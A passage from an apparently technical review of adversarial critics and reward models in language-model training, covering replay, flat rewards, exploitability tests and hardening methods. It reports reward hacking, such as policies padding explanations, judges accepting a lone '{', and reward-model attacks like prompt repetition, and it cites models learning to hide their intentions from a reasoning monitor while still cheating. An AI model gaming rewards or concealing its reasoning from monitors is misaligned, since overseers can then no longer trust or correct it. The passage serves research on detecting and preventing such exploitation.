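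Cai and colleagues also used the finished critic to select answers. They generated 16 answers per problem and had the critic choose between them in a knockout tournament, with four votes per match. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. During training, the critic had only compared expert answers with policy answers, so it had learned something about quality that carried over to pairs of policy answers. However, picking from 16 candidates puts far less optimization pressure on the critic than training against it does.

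RARO's ablations show what the live critic needed to work. The table gives the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the mathematics problems, with a standard error of about 1.9 points.

| Component removed | Accuracy | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | Rewards stay steady |
| Shared network for both roles | 39.4% | None reported |
| Tie option | 38.6% | None reported |
| Pairwise comparison | 36.9% | The policy's reward becomes much noisier |
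| Critic's reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always declares a tie |
| Replay | 35.4% | The critic's reward oscillates, then it always declares a tie |

Removing replay hurt performance most and left the model no better than fine-tuning, which reached 35.7%. With replay, half of the critic's training pairs come from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without it, the policy cycled through a set of tricks, returning to old ones as the critic forgot them. This cycling became severe after about 300 steps. In this run, the policy exploited the critic even though the critic never stopped learning, so continued updating is not sufficient protection.

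A critic that always outputs a tie, like the flat critic in the Dirac-GAN, gives the policy no training signal that favors one answer over another.

RARO was also less stable on poetry, where there is no correct answer to check. The policy's reward, the critic's reward and the quality score all oscillated, although the quality score rose overall. GPT-5 judged poems by the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest tested, better than the human originals 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues add that the critic may score very different answers highly at different points in training, and that RARO needs more training steps than training with a true verifier does.

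### When the critic falls behind

GAD trains its critic without replay, and Ma and colleagues found signs that the critic sometimes stopped tracking the student. Their version replaces half of each critic batch with older comparisons, drawn from a pool of 4,096 that covers about 16 steps. The student still learns only from its latest answers. Before each of 748 updates, they measured how often the critic ranked the teacher's answer above the current student's.

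| Critic's accuracy | GAD | With older comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over time | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Measurements below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

An accuracy below 0.5 means the critic preferred the student's answers more often than not. The student had probably found, briefly, something the critic had not yet learned to penalize, since it is unlikely to have overtaken its teacher for a single step and then fallen back. These figures come from one run, and Ma and colleagues note that they reflect both the student and the critic, because each student produced its own answers for the test.

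Students trained with the pool also wrote better answers, with average scores 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher than GAD's under three judges, for both a Qwen and a Llama student. Ma and colleagues did not measure exploitation directly.

Replay also changes what the critic is estimating. Suppose there are only two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the student only 20%. Trained on fresh answers alone, the best critic scores A above B by

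$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \log 16 \approx 2.77$$

Now suppose that half of the student answers come from a pool in which A and B are equally common. The critic's negative examples are then 35% A and 65% B, and the gap shrinks to

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.65} \approx 2.01$$

Ma and colleagues use this example to show that the pool makes the reward less sensitive to a temporary shift in the student. But GRPO cancels this effect when there are only two kinds of answer. If a group of eight contains two A answers and six B answers, each A gets an advantage of 1.73 and each B gets $-0.58$, whether the gap is 2.77 or 2.01. The pool affects the student only when it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores, which requires at least three kinds of answer or a gap near zero.

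Replay can mislead when the gap is near zero. If the student catches up with the teacher and gives A 80% of the time, fresh answers lead to a gap of zero, so the best critic no longer pushes the student to change. With the same 50/50 pool, the negatives are 65% A, and A still scores about 0.77 higher than the alternative. GRPO turns even that small gap into a full-size push, so the student overshoots the teacher. In GAD with a short pool, the bias fades within about 16 steps as newer answers replace the old ones. It would last longer in RARO, which keeps every past answer. Replay improves the critic's memory, but it also makes the reward partly reflect earlier versions of the student.

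The two training methods also produced different rewards. Ma and colleagues had the final critic from each method rank the same eight answers to each of 128 prompts, and the average rank correlation between the two critics was 0.80. Both critics had learned from the same teacher, but their rankings depended somewhat on which student answers each had trained on.

### Rewards that are nearly flat

A live critic can accurately score the teacher's answers above the student's and still give the student little guidance, because GRPO compares the student's answers only with each other. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 192,000 groups of eight answers from a complete 1,500-step GAD run. In about 8.5% of the groups, the rewards were almost equal, with a spread below 15% of the overall spread at that step. This share was about the same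 early, midway and late in training.

The critic's loss favors such flat rewards. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers both score 0. The average loss is $\log(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.127$. If the student answers score 1 and $-1$ instead, their average score is unchanged but the average loss rises to about 0.181. Cui and colleagues prove that, for any fixed average score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. The loss therefore does not directly train the critic to distinguish a good student answer from a bad one.

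GRPO then magnifies whatever score differences remain, because it divides by the scores' standard deviation. Two answers whose scores differ by 0.01 get advantages of 1 and $-1$, just as they would if the scores differed by 5. If the small difference is noise, it affects the student's update as much as a real difference would. When Cui and colleagues perturbed GAD's advantages by 10%, the top answer in the group changed about a fifth of the time.

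Their remedy adds a term to the critic's loss that pulls each group's scores toward the spacing of a bell curve. The remedy then exaggerates the larger differences before GRPO uses them. The share of groups with nearly flat scores fell below 2%, and the only ones left were groups of eight identical answers. Doubling the number of answers per prompt in GAD, by contrast, barely reduced the problem. With the remedy, a 3-billion-parameter student's judged score on held-out chat prompts rose from 48.4 to 50.2.

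The added term controls how far apart the scores are but not which answer comes first. Eight equally good answers now have to receive clearly different scores, so the critic must rank them by something other than quality. The higher judged scores suggest that its ranking was usually informative, but a wider spread would also amplify a mistaken preference. Cui and colleagues did not test for exploitation.

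### Could policy and critic settle on a hidden exploit?

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about training the policy and critic together. In their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, they argue that a policy and its evaluator often end up "converging on shared blind spots rather than eliminating them", so improving the evaluator may only redirect or conceal the exploitation. If so, the drop in observed cheating after VARL's burst could in principle mean that the policy had found a form of cheating the critic could not recognize.

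The survey's best evidence for concealment is an experiment by Baker and colleagues with models that write code. A second model monitored their written reasoning and was good at spotting reward hacking. But when training penalized whatever the monitor flagged, the models learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions, and they kept cheating. This shows that a policy can learn to evade a monitor, but the monitor was not trained on the policy's new behavior, so it resembles a frozen critic more than one trained alongside the policy.

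The survey also cites Wolf and colleagues, who repeatedly retrained reward models on updated human feedback. This slowed overoptimization, but the gains shrank with each round. The result is evidence that updating helps up to a point, but it doesn't show that the policy and evaluator converged on a hidden exploit. Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes helped a model conceal bad behavior, but they had planted that behavior themselves. None of these experiments trained a critic to tell a policy's output from an expert's, so the warning remains a plausible hypothesis for adversarial critics.

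Language-model critics trained alongside the policy may still be exploitable. GAD's critic starts as a copy of the student, and RARO uses one network for both roles, so the critic may also miss flaws that the policy cannot detect. VARL's critic cannot penalize anything that its feature map removes. RARO's run without replay also shows that optimization pushes a policy toward weaknesses in a critic that is still learning.

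The results with independent checks are evidence against the warning. In VARL's arithmetic task, hidden cheating would have caused a gap between the returned test and the original one, and that gap was 1%. RARO's accuracy in mathematics was also measured against real answers. For chat, stories and poetry, the main check is another language model, which could share the critic's blind spots. Ma and colleagues reduced this risk by using Gemma, from a different model family, as a judge alongside two Qwen models. The advantage over GAD was largest under Gemma, so it does not appear to depend on a weakness that only Qwen models share.

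## How can resistance to exploitation be tested and improved directly?

The best evidence for live critics came from checks that were not used in training, such as VARL's original test files. A direct test of a critic combines such a check with a deliberate search for outputs that the critic scores too highly.

### Exploitability within a budget

A critic's exploitability is the largest gain in its score, without a matching gain in true quality, that an optimizer can find within a stated budget. Write $s(x)$ for the critic's raw score, $Q(x)$ for true quality, and $R_B(x_0)$ for the outputs an optimizer can reach from a starting output $x_0$ with budget $B$. A simple version counts only gains that come with no improvement at all:

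$$E_B = \max_{\substack{x \in R_B(x_0)\\ Q(x) \leq Q(x_0)}} \big[s(x) - s(x_0)\big]$$

The search budget could be a number of queries, gradient steps or GPU hours. Any measured gain is a lower bound, because a better search might find a larger one. To compare critics, we also need to put their scores on a common scale.

Suppose two critics score answers to a question. Each is a lookup table with one score per kind of answer. The critics differ only in the random starting score for one kind of answer that never appears in training.

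| Kind of answer | True quality (out of 10) | Appears in training | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 10 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but clumsy | 6 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 2 | Yes | −2 | −2 |
| Wrong, with a page of headings | 1 | No | −3 | 5 |

As in the belly-slide example, the two critics have identical loss curves, but they give different results when an optimizer starts from the clumsy answer. Under Critic A, the only answer with a higher score is also better, so exploitability is 0. Under Critic B, switching to the page of headings raises the score by 5 points but lowers quality from 6 to 1.

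Whether a test finds this exploit depends on how many tries it makes. If a random search produces the page of headings once in 1,000 tries on average, it has a 1.6% chance of finding it in 16 tries, 63% in 1,000 and more than 99.99% in 10,000. A best-of-16 test would therefore almost always miss the exploit and pass Critic B.

Some flaws can be found with far less searching. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a search through a fixed pool of answer templates for ones that a buggy verifier wrongly accepts. On mathematics, the search found one within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four queries in all of them. It found no failures in strict verifiers at any query budget, but that result covers only the templates in the pool.

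### The duality gap

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, propose a related measure that needs no quality labels. Let $M(D,G)$ be half the GAN objective from the first section. The duality gap is

$$\text{DG}(D,G) = \max_{D'} M(D',G) - \min_{G'} M(D,G')$$

The first term is the objective when the best possible critic faces the current generator. The second is the objective when the best possible generator faces the current critic. The gap is therefore the sum of what each player could gain by changing alone, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

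To estimate how exploitable the networks are, Grnarova and colleagues copy each network and train the copy for a fixed number of steps against its frozen opponent. They use separate sets of real examples to train the GAN, train the copies and measure the result.

With networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is provably at least the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated examples. On CIFAR-10, adding spectral normalization to a standard GAN cut the estimated gap from 2.36 to 0.21 and the FID from 28.65 to 22.25. In another test, a generator got stuck making a single handwritten digit. Its gap was flat but well above zero, revealing a failure that a stable curve could hide.

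The gap measures distance from equilibrium, not how accurately the critic scores true quality. The proof that the gap can reach zero uses a flat critic like the Dirac-GAN's, which gives every output the same score and so cannot rank any two of them.

A large gap is ambiguous as well. In the example above, suppose the generator gives clumsy answers but could switch to any other kind. Moving from a raw score of 0 to a score of $s$ adds

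$$\tfrac12\big[\log(1+e^{s}) - \log 2\big]$$

to the gap. Against Critic A, the best move is to clear answers, which adds 0.72. Against Critic B, it is to pages of headings, which adds 2.16. The first is a real improvement and the second is exploitation, but the formula has no term for quality that could separate them.

The estimate can also be too low. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* that the copies start from the current weights. Trained generators often settle at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero, so training leaves the copy unchanged even though better weights exist.

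In their experiments, which included WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 and face photographs, the usual estimate settled near zero even when training diverged. Adding a little random noise to the copies' starting weights made the estimate clearly positive for the failed runs. The loss curves leveled off in much the same way whether a GAN converged, collapsed or diverged, so they didn't reveal the failures. Neither group measured exploitation.

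### What each test reveals and misses

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Good examples that the critic wrongly rejects, as in BigGAN's test on new photographs | Bad outputs that score highly |
| Perturbation tests | Wrong scores close to known examples, the weakness that robust image critics reduce | Distant outputs, and kinds of change the tester did not try |
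| Fresh classifiers | Flaws left in a finished generator's output, as Pathak and Dufour found | Outputs the generator does not make, and whether the critic rewards the flaws |
| Optimization against a frozen copy | High-scoring outputs within the optimizer's reach | Blind spots the search never reaches, and corrections a live critic would have made |
| Independent ground truth | Whether a higher score comes with higher quality | Outputs nobody checks, and mistakes in the check itself |

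Measuring exploitability requires both a search for high-scoring outputs and a ground truth to check whether those outputs are any good. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task with an exact ground truth. A language model must explain why a program allowed or blocked a request. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so another program can work out exactly which features of a request determined the decision.

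Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several fixed, deliberately flawed verifiers. One of them checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 steps, this verifier's score had reached 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late explanation, the model cited eight features when three mattered. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871.

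They also audited the verifiers before training by measuring how often each one preferred the worse of two explanations. The exploited verifier did so 21% of the time. A verifier with heavy random noise did so 31% of the time, but the noise weakened learning without encouraging padding. The audit therefore also has to record whether a verifier tends to score explanations too high or too low.

A third verifier checked only the final decision and did no better than chance at choosing between explanations. Its reward reached the maximum almost immediately and stayed there, which looks like perfect stability even though 137 of the 150 steps gave the model no learning signal.

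Reliable ground truth is rare, but stronger judges can help detect exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a fixed verifier that checked answers against a list of criteria. Three stronger judges then reviewed every criterion for which the model had gained credit since the last checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these credits that all three judges rejected.

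With a weak verifier, the rate on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But when judges compared whole answers without the list, they preferred the model from before training, even when the strong verifier had supplied the reward. The three judges had worked from the same list as the verifier, so they could not penalize anything the list left out.

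### A quiet run against a faulty judge

Training a policy against a frozen judge reveals a loophole only if the policy tries it often enough. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how often policies try loopholes and how often judges accept them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO. The only reward came from a frozen language-model judge that compared each answer with the correct one. They used no penalty for drifting from the starting model and no critic stabilizer.

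Some of these judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues counted an output as exploitation if it met three conditions:

- It belonged to one of 14 known families of empty or manipulative answers.
- A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, marked it wrong. This is the gold label.
- The judge accepted it.

They evaluated 200 outputs every ten steps. They counted exploitation as having begun when one family's share was at least five percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row. Measuring from the starting level keeps the judge's initial mistakes from counting, and requiring two evaluations does the same for a single chance spike.

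A test of the method used a judge built to accept any answer not placed in the required box. The policy began exploiting this known flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples.

They also trained a policy that had never seen the absurd answers in fine-tuning, against a judge that accepts "{" on 63% of problems. The policy produced only five answers from the 14 families in 76,800 samples, and exploitation never began, so someone watching that run would have had no reason to suspect the judge.

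Yet the judge was just as faulty as before. When Lyu and colleagues changed only the policy, by mixing absurd answers into its fine-tuning data (a step they call seeding), the same judge was exploitable in all three runs on hard problems.

They explain the difference with a quantity called exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

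Here $N$ is the number of samples per step (256), $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. A pattern that appears in 2% of samples and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.

In the main runs, a family collected between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began. Five samples in 300 steps yield at most 0.017 rewards per step, so even 234 rewards would take about 14,000 steps.

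Exploitation began in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false positive rate in only six. Someone auditing only the judge would therefore often have identified the wrong loophole.

Problem difficulty mattered too. No run on easy problems led to exploitation, even for some patterns with high exposure. On hard problems, an accepted exploit is often one of the few rewarded answers in its group, so GRPO gives it about 2.6 times the advantage.

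A training run with no visible exploitation shows that one policy, on one set of problems, did not collect enough rewards from a loophole to learn to exploit it. A longer run, harder problems or different fine-tuning data could still lead to exploitation. The same applies to a GAN whose generator never produces samples close to those its critic misjudges.

Blocking one exploit may not help for long, either. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the previously winning pattern in two runs, a different one took over, only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. Their count also covers only the 14 known families, so it would miss a new kind of exploit.

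### Hardening reward models against edited text

A reward model is a network that learns from pairs of answers to score the preferred one higher. Developers usually freeze it before training a policy against it. It is unclear what counts as a small change to text.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) avoids this problem by judging an attack's success by how the model ranks answers. In most of the paper's attacks, a program edits the rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one. Sentence injection succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence to the preferred answer raises that answer's score.

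The researchers harden a model by editing its training texts and penalizing it whenever it scores an edited version above the original. They also apply projected gradient descent (PGD) to the numerical vectors that represent the words. The table compares an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model with one hardened at medium strength by a combination of these methods. The average number of edits is in brackets, with each failed attack counted as 512 edits.

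| Attack | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to characters and words | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| HotFlip, which picks replacements using the model's gradient | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Swaps suggested by a second language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Sentence injection | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Testing with too small a search for attacks can make a model look more resistant than it is. Tamber and colleagues show this with a hardened retriever, a model that scores documents for a search engine. Simple edits fooled it 9% of the time under a small search, but 78% of the time when the search could try 16 times as many edits.

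Defenses also transferred poorly between kinds of attack. At its strongest setting, PGD training alone made it somewhat harder to attack the reward model with simple edits to answers, but raised the success rate of sentence injection from 2.33% to 4.01%.

Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against reward models of the same size. The strongest hardening made the 8-billion-parameter reward model very slightly worse on held-out preference pairs, with a development loss of 0.158 against 0.157, while the 3-billion-parameter model's loss improved from 0.184 to 0.182. The hardened 8-billion-parameter model still produced better policies. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak, a language-model judge preferred answers from the policy trained against the hardened model 46.5% of the time and the ordinary policy's answers 42.5% of the time. With a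 stronger penalty, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%.

Development loss is a poor guide to which reward model will resist exploitation, because it is measured on ordinary pairs of answers, while training pushes a policy toward unusual answers that score well. The gains are modest, and Tamber and colleagues did not count exploits during policy training. The new policies drifted less from the starting model, which is consistent with less exploitation but does not prove it.

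Hardening the 3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours on four H100 GPUs, and running the HotFlip test took another day on one GPU. Tamber and colleagues did not test some known attacks, such as swaps based on synonym lists, and they did not run the editing attacks on the hardened 8-billion-parameter models.

### Training a policy to find the flaws

Editing an existing answer explores only part of what a policy could write. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train a language model to attack. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as a rough check on quality. If $s_1$ is the target's score and $s_2$ the second model's, the attacker's reward is

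$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} s_1 - \lambda s_2 & \text{if } s_1 > T \\ s_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ makes the second case always worse than the first, so the attacker needs answers that the target scores above $T$. Among those answers, with $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, the attacker gets the most reward for ones that the second model scores very low.

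The table shows how often an attack raised the target's score above that of an ordinary answer the judge considered better. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method. Llama 405B is a large language model.

| Reward model | Success, human judges | Success, Llama 405B as judge | A flaw the attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 100% | 99% | Repeating the prompt scores highly |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer can score highly |
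| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 82% | Answers without punctuation can score highly |

An older attack that swaps in synonyms succeeded at most 20% of the time according to the human judges. The gap between 83% and 24% is a reason for caution about using a language model as ground truth. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers may also fool such judges.

One paper hardens a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary answer beats an adversarial one, then retraining from scratch. After two rounds, the paper's own attack stopped working. Policies trained on real preference data could then improve for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. The paper mentions no gradient penalty or spectral normalization, and other models judged the policies.

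In a separate experiment that used a large reward model as the gold standard, the best policy improved only slightly. The main benefit was that quality fell less as training continued.

The whole process took 672 GPU hours on A100s, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. Adv-RM also depends on the two reward models disagreeing, so it cannot find a flaw they share. And although the original attack failed after two rounds, a different attack or a longer search might still succeed.

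Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a detector. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to exploit a frozen reward model while an "auditor" network learns to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. When a new policy trains, the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious answers. The auditor also helped suppress exploits in domains it had not trained on. But it is also a learned scorer, so a policy could in principle learn to get past it.

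A learned verifier can be checked against ground truth during training, which avoids relying on a second learned scorer. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes a program generator that reached the top score of a frozen, learned verifier within about 15 steps, while its true reward stayed at 0.178. In another run, researchers executed 25 of the generator's programs every 25 steps and refitted the verifier to the results. After 250 such checks, the true reward was 0.297 and still rising. The refitted verifier tended to underrate the generator's programs, so inflated scores no longer lasted. The same kind of training reached 0.869 with a verifier that was correct from the start, and the learned verifier was too simple to close that gap.
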